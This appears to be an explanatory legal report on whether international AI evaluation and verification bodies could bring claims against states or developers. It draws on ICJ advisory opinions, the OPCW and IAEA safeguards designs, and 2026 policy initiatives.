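# Legal standing and enforcement options for international AI evaluation and verification bodies

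## What would it mean for an AI verification body to have legal standing?

An AI verification body is an organisation that checks whether states or companies follow agreed rules on artificial intelligence. It may inspect the buildings where AI systems run, test the systems or review records. Legal standing is the entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court or tribunal. If a government turns inspectors away or a company deceives them, standing determines whether the body can go to court itself or must rely on someone else to do so.

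No court has decided a claim by an AI verification body, so lawyers have to rely mostly on the general law of international organisations and the record of older inspectorates. International organisations are bodies that states set up, usually by treaty, with a legal existence separate from their members. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A court would be free to reject an analogy between the IAEA and an AI verification body.

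*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses of large numbers of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, such as a hidden data centre. It describes six methods: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Cheats could probably get round the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also found most of the technology unready, but pointed out that physical access can often substitute for it, since inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and put up cameras. The law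 matters in large part because a body that cannot yet verify from a distance depends on physical access, and the law determines whether anyone has to grant it.

### Why the question is live

On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators (bodies that test AI systems and report on them). They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas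 Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative the same day in a post that Asianet Newsable (2026) reproduced.

The Call is not binding. As Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it sets up no UN agency, capability thresholds or compulsory testing regime, and the United States and China were not among the signatories at launch. Its wording also leaves the legal design open. An institution that "enables" verification might send out its own inspectors, or it might supply methods and training to governments that do the inspecting themselves. In the second case, the institution would conduct no inspections that could be refused, so it would have no refusal of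 its own to complain about.

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados, asking states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, he and his hosts issued a softer call for states to "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, described the closing text as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, but through compatible national approaches rather than a single global one. States could organise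 such oversight without creating a new body that could sue.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents. A month earlier, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

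### Five questions that people run together

A body's "standing" may mean any of five things, each with its own legal test. A claimant needs to meet all five tests.

1. Does the body exist in law? Lawyers call this legal personality: the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. It is always personality under some particular legal system. A company exists under the law of the country that registered it, and that alone does not make it a person in international law.
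2. Did the defendant owe the duty to this claimant? This is standing in the strict sense. A body has it if the defendant owed the duty to the body, or if the law lets the body enforce a duty that the defendant owed to someone else.
3. Does this court have power over this defendant? The term is jurisdiction. In international law it rests on consent, which states often give in advance through a dispute clause, a treaty term that sends disputes to a named court, tribunal or procedure.
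4. What can the court order? Possible remedies include a declaration that the defendant broke its duty, an order to perform the duty, and compensation.
5. Who makes the defendant obey? This is enforcement. A national court can usually call on officials to collect a fine or seize property. International courts have no such officials of their own.

Suppose a state has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a treaty that lets the agency verify nuclear material, and then bars the agency's inspectors from a site the agreement covers. The agency has legal personality, meaning that it exists in law, and it has standing because the state owed it the access. But if the agency took the state to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, the case would fail immediately for lack of jurisdiction, because the court's Statute allows only states to be parties to the disputes it decides.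 If the state had agreed to arbitrate this kind of dispute, the arbitrators could hear the claim and might order the state to admit the inspectors. If the state ignored the order, the agency would have succeeded on the first four questions, but its inspectors would still have no access to the site.

People most often confuse standing with legal personality. States can give a new organisation full legal personality, a headquarters and a staff, but still word the treaty so that members owe their duties only to each other. The organisation could then sign contracts and own buildings, but without some further rule it could not bring a complaint in its own name against a member that denied it access.

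The remedies a court can order deserve more attention than they usually get. Money satisfies most successful claimants, but it cannot replace the information an inspectorate loses when it is denied access, such as how many chips were in a building at a given time. Speed also matters, because operators can move chips and alter records. If a court orders access three years late, the evidence may be gone.

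### Four kinds of body

What a body can do in court depends heavily on how it was created, but public debate uses loose terms for these bodies. *A Call for Control* uses the word "institution", which can mean almost anything. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions, uses "institution" and "organization" interchangeably. Its definition covers formal organisations with a founding document (such as the World Health Organization), small secretariats that service a treaty, and informal groupings such as the G7. That breadth is sensible for a survey of policy ideas, but the differences between these bodies matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Government institutes and private testers also matter here, although they are not international institutions.

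A treaty-based organisation has the strongest starting position because its founding treaty sets its powers and can give it legal personality, rights against its members and access to a tribunal. The World AI Cooperation Organization is the current example in AI. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026).

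An intergovernmental network without a treaty is a looser arrangement, in which government bodies agree to work together under a shared name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes one example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and reviewed a first joint test of a Meta model. The network has since produced shared guidance for evaluators. This work is useful, but a mission statement does not normally create a legal person. If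 a developer (a company or other organisation that trains or releases AI models) misled the network, any claim would probably have to come from one of the members.

A national institute is part of one state's government or answers to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the government would presumably be the named party in any lawsuit over its work. That solves the problem of legal personality, because states are persons in international law and can sue in their own courts. But it also means that ministers decide whether to sue, and they may have trade or diplomatic reasons not to.

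A private evaluator, such as the American non-profit METR, exists under national law like any other company or charity and gets access to models on terms it negotiates with developers. It can sue to enforce its contracts, but it generally has no claim under international law against a state that obstructs it unless a treaty gives it one.

### Two cases

Two invented cases make these distinctions easier to apply. Both assume that a treaty on advanced AI has set up a verification body.

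In a hypothetical refused inspection, State A has joined a treaty that lets the verification body's inspectors enter data centres that members have declared. Inspectors arrive at one of State A's data centres to count chips, and officials keep them out. Nobody outside knows whether the chips are running a huge, forbidden training job or serving a chatbot.

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in itself, and that other parties could presume a substantive violation behind it, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty's wording determines what the body has to prove. If refusal is a breach, the body only has to prove that its inspectors had a right to enter and that officials stopped them, but if the treaty forbids only the training job, it has to prove what happened inside a building it could not inspect.

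In the withheld model case, the wrongdoer is a company, Developer D, based in State A. D must submit its most capable model to evaluators working for the body. Instead, it gives them a weaker model than the one it runs, along with false training records. The evaluators report that the model is safe, which may well be true of the weaker model.

Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties of cross-border testing is making sure evaluators have the correct model. One approach they describe uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. With it, a verifier could check that the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are the same in the test as in actual use. To detect false records, a verifier could re-run some of the declared computing jobs in a data centre that all parties trust and compare the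 results. Neither method is dependable yet against a well-resourced state, so proof of deception might well come from an employee.

The main legal difference between the cases is that State A has accepted the treaty and Developer D has not. A company does not become a party to a treaty when the state it operates in joins. The same five questions therefore have different answers in each case.

| Question | The refused inspection | The withheld model |
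|---|---|---|
| Personality | Does the treaty make the body a person in international law? | Do the courts of State A recognise the body as a legal person? |
| Standing | Did State A owe access to the body, or only to the other parties? | Does a contract or statute oblige Developer D to deal honestly with the body? |
| Jurisdiction | Has State A accepted a tribunal that can hear an organisation's claim? | Which national court has power over Developer D? |
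| Remedy | A declaration of breach, or an order to admit the inspectors | Disclosure of the real records and model, or damages |
| Enforcement | Pressure from other states | Fines or seizure of assets by national authorities |

A 2026 dispute fairly closely resembled the case of the withheld model, though no one alleged false records. The AI Security Institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. In September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before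 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Britain had legal personality, but standing would have been the obstacle because a voluntary arrangement may contain no duty that a court would enforce. Neither outlet mentioned a treaty requiring the United States to give Britain access. Ministers sought a political solution instead. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reportedly lobbied for a reversal, and in October he announced that testing of the latest models was under way. When reporters asked how lasting the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about permanence.

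## When can an international body bring a claim in its own name?

Any state can bring an international claim in its own name against another state. An international organisation can do so only if its members gave it that capacity, either expressly in its founding treaty or by implication. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), and lawyers for an AI verification body would almost certainly start there.

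### The killing of a UN mediator

On 17 September 1948, assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and Colonel André Sérot, a French military observer. The UN wanted reparation from Israel, which did not become a member until May 1949. But the UN Charter, its founding treaty, did not settle whether the UN could make such a claim. In December 1948 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Such an opinion answers a legal question from an authorised body and is not binding unless a treaty makes it so.

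The Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim against a state responsible for an injury to one of its agents, both for its own losses and for those of the victim or his family. If the UN could claim for the victim or his family, the Assembly also wanted to know how this would affect the rights of the victim's own country.

The judges defined an international claim broadly, to include a formal protest, a request for an inquiry, negotiation, and a request to go before a tribunal where one is available. A verification body with the capacity to claim could therefore protest as soon as a state turned its inspectors away, even if no tribunal had jurisdiction.

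The International Court of Justice next asked whether the UN had legal personality. The Charter gave the UN its own organs and tasks, obliged members to assist it and to carry out Security Council decisions, and gave it legal capacity and immunities on their territory. The UN also made treaties with its own members, which would make little sense unless it was a legal person separate from them. The Court concluded that the UN was an international person, though not a state and still less a "super-State".

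Legal personality alone did not establish that the UN could bring claims. States hold every right that international law recognises, but an organisation's rights depend on its purposes and functions. The judges therefore asked whether the UN needed to bring claims to do its job. They thought it did, because it could not work effectively if a claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. They inferred that the members had given it the capacity to claim.

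That inference is stronger for a large AI verification body than for a small one, because five foreign ministries can coordinate a complaint far more easily than 58. The judges also gave a reason that applies however many members there are. They could not suppose that when one member breaks its obligations and damages the organisation, all the others must combine to bring the claim.

### Damage to the organisation and damage to its agents

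All the judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself. They said this included harm to its administration, its property and "the interests of which it is the guardian", and gave the example of compensation the UN had paid to an injured agent.

Whether the UN could claim for damage to the victim was a harder question, and the judges split 11 to 4. Traditionally, a person's own state claims for injuries to that person abroad. The majority refused to extend this rule by treating UN staff as UN nationals. It relied instead on an implied power, meaning one that the treaty does not spell out but that the organisation needs to perform its duties. The UN sends people into dangerous places, and an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might lose his independence. The majority therefore held that the UN could protect its agents itself by asserting its own right rather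 than theirs. Because the right is the UN's, it can claim whatever the agent's nationality, even if he is a citizen of the state that injured him.

Israel later paid for both kinds of damage from Sérot's death, according to JTA's *Israel Pays Reparations to U.N. in Death of French Observer*. It reimbursed the UN $25,233 for its own expenses, which were $25,000 it had given Sérot's widow and $233 in funeral costs. Israel paid another $575 on a claim the UN presented for his 89-year-old father.

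The UN and Israel settled the Bernadotte claim by negotiation and an exchange of notes. In a survey of practice, the International Law Commission (2024), a UN body of legal experts, found that organisations seem to negotiate more often than they arbitrate, and go to international courts even less often. The capacity to claim is useful mainly because it gives an organisation leverage in negotiations. The Commission has been drafting guidelines on these disputes, but they would not give an AI body a right to sue because they are only recommendations, as Fife (2026) explained when he presented the latest text in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

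### Bodies that may not be separate from their members

The UN was a fairly easy case because it had so many organs and powers. An AI treaty might create much less, such as an annual meeting of the parties with a panel of experts attached. Reinisch's *First report on the settlement of international disputes* (2023), written for the Commission, proposed that an international organisation needs at least one organ that can express a will distinct from that of its members. A panel that only passes on the parties' collective view would fail this test. Reinisch admits that the distinction is often hard to draw in practice.

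A body inside another organisation may also lack legal personality. In 2012 the International Court of Justice considered the Global Mechanism, which serves the UN's treaty on desertification and was housed in the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The judges found that the Mechanism had no power to make contracts or agreements, so it needed a host to act for it. If states placed an AI inspection unit inside an existing organisation on similar terms, the host would probably have to bring any claim over a refused inspection. The host might prefer not to if it had other business with the state concerned.

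Drafters can avoid most of this uncertainty with one sentence giving the body international legal personality. Few founding treaties did this expressly before the 1990s, but the treaty that created the International Criminal Court does, and an AI treaty could copy it. Without such a sentence, the body could still have personality, since lawyers now generally accept that international organisations have it as a rule. They disagree mainly about where it comes from. One theory traces it to the will of the founding states, express or implied. Another holds that it follows from the organisation's existence. A compromise between the two presumes it when the organisation does things that only a legal person could do.

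### Can the body claim against a state that never joined?

Israel was not a UN member when Bernadotte died, so the judges had to decide whether a non-member could deny that the UN had the capacity to bring a claim. They held that it could not, because fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a body with "objective international personality, and not merely personality recognized by them alone".

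The judges did not explain what a smaller group of states could create, which matters for AI because the first verification bodies may have few members. Two states are enough to found an international organisation, as the court confirmed in 2010 in a case about a river commission whose only members were Argentina and Uruguay. The harder problem is whether non-members have to accept such an organisation.

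On one view, any international organisation can have legal personality that every state must recognise, including non-members. Reinisch cites the international lawyer James Crawford, who saw good reasons to extend the 1949 ruling to all organisations and wrote that practice had already done so. On another view, non-members may refuse to recognise an organisation, as the Soviet Union did with the European Economic Community. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker take a middle position in their textbook on international institutions. They would let organisations of a universal character, but not closed ones, rely on the 1949 reasoning against non-members.

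Recent practice favours the broad view, according to Reinisch. Still, a body with few members would be unwise to rely on it. The World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 signatories, a much smaller share of the world's states than the fifty in the 1949 opinion. If Schermers and Blokker are right that universal character matters more than the number of members, a body open to every state would have a better argument than a closed group of allies of the same size.

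The dispute has limited bearing on inspections, because a state that never joined the AI treaty has not promised to admit inspectors. The body would therefore usually have no broken promise to complain about, even if non-members had to recognise its legal personality. The judges in 1949 assumed that the non-member was responsible for the injury and gave no view on how that responsibility might arise. If a non-member does sign an inspection agreement with the body, its signature is evidence that it recognises the body as a legal person.

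Legal personality would matter more if a non-member harmed the body in some other way. Suppose police in a non-member state detain an inspector who is changing planes there and copy confidential files from her laptop. If the detention broke a rule protecting the body's staff, the body would want to protest in its own name. On the narrow view, the non-member could refuse to deal with the body and insist on hearing from the inspector's own government, which may not want a dispute.

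### What an organisation has no power to do

An organisation gets its powers from the express terms of its founding treaty and from what those terms imply. Unlike a state, it has no general competence, because its members give it powers only for particular purposes. Lawyers call this limit the principle of speciality. The best-known example is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), in which the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO).

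In May 1993 the WHO's assembly of member states voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. The WHO is a UN specialised agency, a separate organisation with a formal link to the UN, and such an agency may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The judges accepted that the question was a legal one and that the WHO was generally authorised to request opinions, but they declined by 11 votes to 3 to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's activities.

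The judges based their reasoning on what the WHO needed to know to do its work. Its constitution lists 22 functions, and the judges agreed that these let it deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects would be the same whether or not an attack was lawful, so the WHO did not need a ruling on legality. The WHO's assembly had pointed out that prevention is the only real treatment for the effects of nuclear war, and that prevention requires clear law. The judges replied that the WHO could pursue prevention only within its listed functions. They added that the regulation of armaments and disarmament was a matter for the UN itself, outside the competence of specialised agencies.

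The case concerned a request for an opinion, so it applies to a claim against a state only by analogy. A verification body would be much better placed than the WHO, because its job is to find out whether states are keeping the rules, and a state's legal duty to admit inspectors bears directly on that job. But if the treaty covered only the size of training runs, for example, the body could hardly bring a claim over a member's use of AI to choose targets in a war.

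The remark about disarmament may be a bigger problem. Some governments might want to make an AI body a specialised agency, because that would give it a recognised place in the UN system. If they also expected it to police military AI, an accused state could cite the 1996 opinion against the body. Clear treaty wording would help but might not be enough, because the judges also read the WHO's powers in light of how the Charter divides work across the UN system.

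Drafters can also exclude an implied power by accident. The 1996 opinion repeats an older ruling that an organisation may exercise its functions fully "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions on it". If an AI treaty provides that the council alone shall respond to violations, and lists warnings and suspension as the available responses, State A could argue that the list is complete and rules out a lawsuit. The body would be in a stronger position if the treaty did not address responses to violations at all.

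### Who inside the body decides to sue?

An organisation acts through its organs, so it can use its power to claim only if one of them is willing to do so. Most organisations have a secretariat of permanent staff, a council of some member states and an assembly of all of them. In the known disputes, the secretariat usually handled the discussions, while the organs made up of member states took or authorised the more serious steps.

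After the 1949 opinion, the UN Secretary-General submitted the Bernadotte claim to Israel in April 1950 under the authority of a General Assembly resolution from the previous December, as Israel noted in a letter that the United Nations (1950) published. Much later, private litigants in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert. The Secretary-General and his lawyers pressed Malaysia at length to respect Cumaraswamy's immunity, sent an envoy and proposed settlement terms. When the talks failed, the envoy recommended that the Economic and Social Council, an organ of member states, request an advisory opinion.

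Italy's dispute with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), described by the International Law Commission, followed a similar course. Italian courts had let the FAO's landlord sue it despite its immunity. The FAO's council put the matter on its agenda and asked the Italian government to find a solution. By 1984 the FAO was considering arbitration or an advisory opinion, but the two sides negotiated a settlement and neither was needed.

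An assembly can also make the demand itself. In a resolution on peacekeeping funds, the General Assembly asked Israel to pay $2.4 million for damage from the 1996 shelling of a UN compound in southern Lebanon. An Israeli official called the request "ridiculous", JTA reported.

The weakness of letting member states decide whether to bring a claim is that the accused state may be one of them. The charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations expressly gives it legal personality, but its members decide by consultation and consensus. If an AI body worked this way, a member accused of a violation could block the claim against itself.

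Majority voting helps less than one might expect. Suppose a council of 30 states must approve any claim by two-thirds of the votes cast, and everyone votes. Approval takes 20 votes, so State A needs only ten allies to block a claim. Barring State A from voting on its own case would not change this, because two-thirds of 29 is slightly more than 19, so approval would still take 20 votes. Under a simple majority, State A would need 14 allies to block the claim if it could vote and 15 if it could not.

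A treaty could instead let the head of the secretariat bring claims over access without needing a vote. States may resist this because members would pay for the lawsuits, which can spoil negotiations. They would probably accept a power limited to refused inspections more readily than a general power to sue.

A vote to bring a claim does not give an international body the power to bring it. In the WHO case, supporters argued that the International Court of Justice should presume the request valid because the WHO's assembly had adopted it by the required majority. The Court answered that following the right procedure and having the power to act are separate matters. A General Assembly resolution welcoming the WHO's request did not change the result. State A could therefore object that the wrong organ approved the claim, or that no organ could have approved it.

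### The refused inspection

State A, which turned inspectors away from a declared data centre, is a member of the treaty, so it could not use the arguments available to a non-member. If the body has its own staff, a council that takes decisions and the power to make agreements with states, a tribunal would probably find that it has legal personality even if the treaty does not expressly grant it. The body would also have a strong argument that it has an implied power to bring a claim, because its members created it to carry out inspections.

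The damage is harder to measure. The wasted flights and staff time might come to a few thousand dollars, but the main loss is that nobody knows what the chips were doing. The body could argue that reliable verification is one of the "interests of which it is the guardian", a phrase from the 1949 opinion. That would be a new use of the phrase, and a tribunal might prefer to declare that State A broke its duty without awarding money for the missing information.

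If guards injured an inspector at the gate, the body would have a much stronger case. It could claim for its own costs and for the inspector's injuries, even if she was a citizen of State A, provided that State A had broken a duty meant to protect the body's staff.

The body's director could probably protest the same day. Going to a tribunal might need a council vote, which State A would try to block by finding ten allies. In either case, the claim would have to rest on a duty that State A owed to the body itself. The International Court of Justice set that condition for the UN in 1949, by 10 votes to 5, when it answered the General Assembly's question about the rights of the victim's own country.

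## Which obligations are owed to the body itself?

When State A joined the AI treaty, it promised to let inspectors into its declared data centres. It may have made that promise to the other member states, to the verification body, or to both. If it promised only the other states, the body has no claim of its own over the lost access. Treaties rarely settle the point in one sentence, so a tribunal would have to work it out from the wording and structure of the whole treaty.

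A body can hold rights under a treaty it never signed. The UN is not a party to its own Charter, but in the 1949 Bernadotte opinion the International Court of Justice treated the members' duty to assist the UN as part of their relationship with the organisation. The Court also said that the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities creates rights and duties between the UN and each state that joins the convention. An AI body could use the same reasoning, but it would be better off if its treaty stated which obligations are owed to it.

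### Two treaty designs

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty among states. Its Article VIII establishes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and assigns verification to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. Other articles require each member to provide access for on-site inspection but do not specify who holds the right to that access.

The OPCW could reasonably argue that members owe access to it as well as to each other. They created it to ensure that they carry out the convention, and Article XIV provides for disputes between a member and the organisation, which would be odd if members owed it nothing. A member that refused entry would answer that only states are parties, that they can amend the convention without the OPCW's agreement, and that the convention leaves the response to violations to organs made up of member states.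 The OPCW's position is stronger where the text names it. Article VIII says that the organisation "shall enjoy" legal capacity, privileges and immunities on members' territory, so a member that seized its equipment would probably breach a duty to the OPCW itself.

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons promises the other parties that it will accept safeguards. It then signs a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, on standard terms set out in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). If the state later bars inspectors, it breaches its obligations to both the other parties and the IAEA.

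The agency's claim is much easier to make under the second treaty, which gives it a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to the state's nuclear material. The state must supply information about the material and the facilities, and must take the steps inspectors need to do their work. Either side can demand binding arbitration of most disputes about the agreement, and if the other side will not appoint an arbitrator, it can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. The agency could therefore seek arbitration if the state locked inspectors out of a facility. The exception is a finding by the agency's board that it cannot verify that the state has kept its material out of weapons, which the state could not use arbitration to overturn.

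Any amendment to the safeguards agreement needs the consent of both the state and the agency, so other governments cannot negotiate away the agency's access. This protection ends if the state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the treaty.

The agency also has duties, which give the state possible defences. It must request no more information than it needs, protect commercial secrets and avoid undue interference. A state can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors examine it there. An AI treaty could treat model weights the same way. If inspectors then demanded a copy of the weights to take away, State A could refuse without breaching the treaty.

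Under one clause in the IAEA terms, international law governs claims between the parties for damage "resulting from the implementation of safeguards". The clause fits a claim that an inspector broke a machine, but it is poorly suited to an inspectorate's claim over a refused inspection, because the complaint is that safeguards were not implemented. An AI version of the clause should also cover damage from a failure to implement them.

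The main drawback of the nuclear design is that the body needs a separate agreement with every state, and a government can delay signing. But drafters can combine the two designs. The OPCW's secretariat already negotiates agreements with individual members on how verification will work, subject to its council's approval. If an AI body did the same and the agreement expressly gave its inspectors a right of entry, the body could rely on that agreement instead of arguing about the main treaty.

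### What else could a member owe the body?

A state's duty to provide information can cover companies that have promised the body nothing. The IAEA terms cover peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and they make the state responsible for the inspectors' ability to do their job. Under similar wording in an AI treaty, State A would owe the body accurate information about Developer D's models. If D handed over a weaker model with false records, the body could bring a claim against State A for State A's own failure to provide accurate information. That claim would be fairly simple if State A had promised to ensure the information was accurate. If it had only agreed to make reasonable efforts, the body would have to show what State A should have done to catch D.

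Immunities protect the inspection as well as the inspector. Under the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have the inviolability of diplomats from their arrival in a country until they leave, and they stay protected afterwards for official acts. Under the rules, they have these privileges for the sake of the convention, not for their personal benefit. If an inspector were arrested for photographing a cooling system, the body would still have its own complaint, even though the inspector might be willing to drop the matter to get home quickly.

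The state where the body has its headquarters owes it more than other members do, usually under a separate host agreement. An evaluation laboratory would need secure premises, a reliable power supply and many chips, some of which might be subject to trade controls. The UN's privileges convention exempts the organisation from import and export restrictions on articles for its official use. A similar exemption would give an AI body legal grounds to object if its host held testing hardware at customs.

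Unpaid dues are probably the easiest breach to prove. OPCW members pay according to the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership between the two organizations. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach the total it owed for the previous two full years, unless the failure to pay was beyond its control. Under the same rule, if State A owed an AI body $3 million a year, it would lose its vote once its arrears reached $6 million. State A might argue that losing the vote is the only penalty the treaty allows, but the body could reply that State A still owes the money.

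### The duty to cooperate in good faith

Even a long treaty will not cover every form of obstruction. A state might admit inspectors in principle but take ten weeks to issue their visas, or answer every letter with a request for clarification. The body could then invoke a general duty to cooperate, which the International Court of Justice has developed in two advisory opinions.

Egypt had hosted a WHO regional office in Alexandria since 1949. In 1979, amid political tension in the Middle East, several Arab states asked to move it to another country. Egypt objected that the request was politically motivated. In May 1980, a regional committee voted 19 to 1 to recommend a move to Amman, and 17 Arab states then announced a boycott of the Alexandria office. A clause in the 1951 host agreement allowed either side to end the agreement on two years' notice if a year of talks about revising it failed.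 Members disagreed about whether the clause covered moving the office, so the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether it applied.

In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951 between the WHO and Egypt*, the International Court of Justice (1980) decided that it did not need to settle the meaning of the clause. It found that Egypt's membership of the WHO was enough to create mutual duties of cooperation and good faith, and that the host relationship consisted essentially of such duties. By 12 votes to 1, the court held that both sides had to consult about the conditions for a move and, if the WHO decided to go ahead, negotiate the arrangements. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice, but the court left the length of that notice to the parties.

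An AI body could rely on the 1980 opinion even if its treaty had no clause on cooperation. State A would at least have to discuss the refused inspection, and ignoring the body's letters would be a further breach. But the duties in that opinion were procedural, and they bound the WHO as much as Egypt. A state that attended every meeting in good faith and still refused to admit inspectors might not have breached them.

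The second opinion went further. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws ending cooperation with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN General Assembly then asked what Israel owed the UN, other organisations and other states working in the occupied Palestinian territory. In *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025), the judges found by 10 votes to 1 that Israel must cooperate in good faith by giving the UN "every assistance" in any action it takes there under the Charter. They concluded that Israel may not obstruct the UN's functions and must consult and negotiate when it disagrees with the UN.

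Much of this rested on the Charter's express promise to assist the UN. Drafters of an AI treaty would be wise to copy that promise, because without it the body would have to rely on the more limited duties from 1980.

By the same margin, the judges found that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN's premises, property and staff, which continue to apply during armed conflict. Two participants had argued that security concerns could justify limits on those immunities, citing doubts about UNRWA's neutrality and alleged abuse of immunities by its staff. The judges accepted that immunity does not cover activities outside a staff member's functions or contrary to the UN's purposes. But they held that a state must use the existing procedures, such as asking the Secretary-General to waive a person's immunity, and cannot act on its own assessment alone. State A could well accuse an inspector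 of spying for a rival AI company. If the AI treaty had similar rules, State A could ask the body to investigate her or waive her immunity, but it could not arrest her first.

Aaj English TV's *World Court says Israel must ensure basic needs of Palestinians* reports that Vice-President Julia Sebutinde voted against the opinion's findings on cooperation and immunities, and that Israel rejected the opinion over UNRWA's alleged links to Hamas. Some argued that the Court should not answer because it would have to make findings about disputed and changing facts. All eleven judges voted to answer, but they said the Assembly had not asked them to decide whether Israel had broken its obligations.

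For an AI body, the most important limit is consent. The judges said that the UN's presence and activities on Israel's own territory depend on Israel's agreement. They treated the occupied territory differently because Israel has no sovereignty there. State A's data centre is on its own territory, so its lawyers would certainly quote the passage on consent. The body could reply that State A consented when it joined a treaty that provides for inspections. That should be a good answer for a declared data centre. If the treaty covered only declared sites, however, the reply would be weak for a suspected hidden site, because a general duty to cooperate is unlikely to create a right of entry that the members left out.

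The aftermath of the opinion shows that a clear statement of duty may change little. On 29 December 2025, Israel's parliament amended the law to restrict UNRWA further. Two days later, the UN Secretary-General's spokesman cited the opinion and called for the immediate repeal of the law and its amendments (United Nations, 2025).

### Who counts as injured?

The usual starting point for deciding who may complain of a breach is the set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission finished in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often treat many of them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 42, reproduced in *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (United Nations, 2001), a state counts as injured if the duty breached was owed to it individually. If the duty was owed to a group of states or to the international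 community as a whole, a state counts as injured when the breach "specially affects" it, or when the breach radically changes the position of all the states owed the duty with respect to their own further performance.

The third route suits arms control. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party restrains itself only on the understanding that the others do too. If an AI treaty capped the size of training runs and State A secretly exceeded the cap, every other party might reasonably question why it should still comply.

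Article 48 lets a state complain even if it is not injured in any of these ways. The duty breached must either protect a collective interest of a group to which that state belongs or be owed to the international community as a whole. Such a state can demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer guarantee it will not happen again. It can ask for reparation only on behalf of the injured state or of those the duty was meant to benefit. Other parties to an AI treaty might enforce it on this basis even if they have suffered no special loss.

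Both articles refer only to claims by states. A second set of articles, the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), lets organisations bring claims, but its article 1 limits the set to wrongful acts by organisations and to states' responsibility in connection with an organisation's conduct. According to an earlier draft commentary from the United Nations, the articles "do not address questions relating to the invocation of responsibility of States". So neither set covers a claim by an organisation against a state for the state's own breach, which is the claim an AI verification body would most want to bring.

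| Who is claiming? | Against a state | Against an international organisation |
|---|---|---|
| A state | 2001 articles | 2011 articles |
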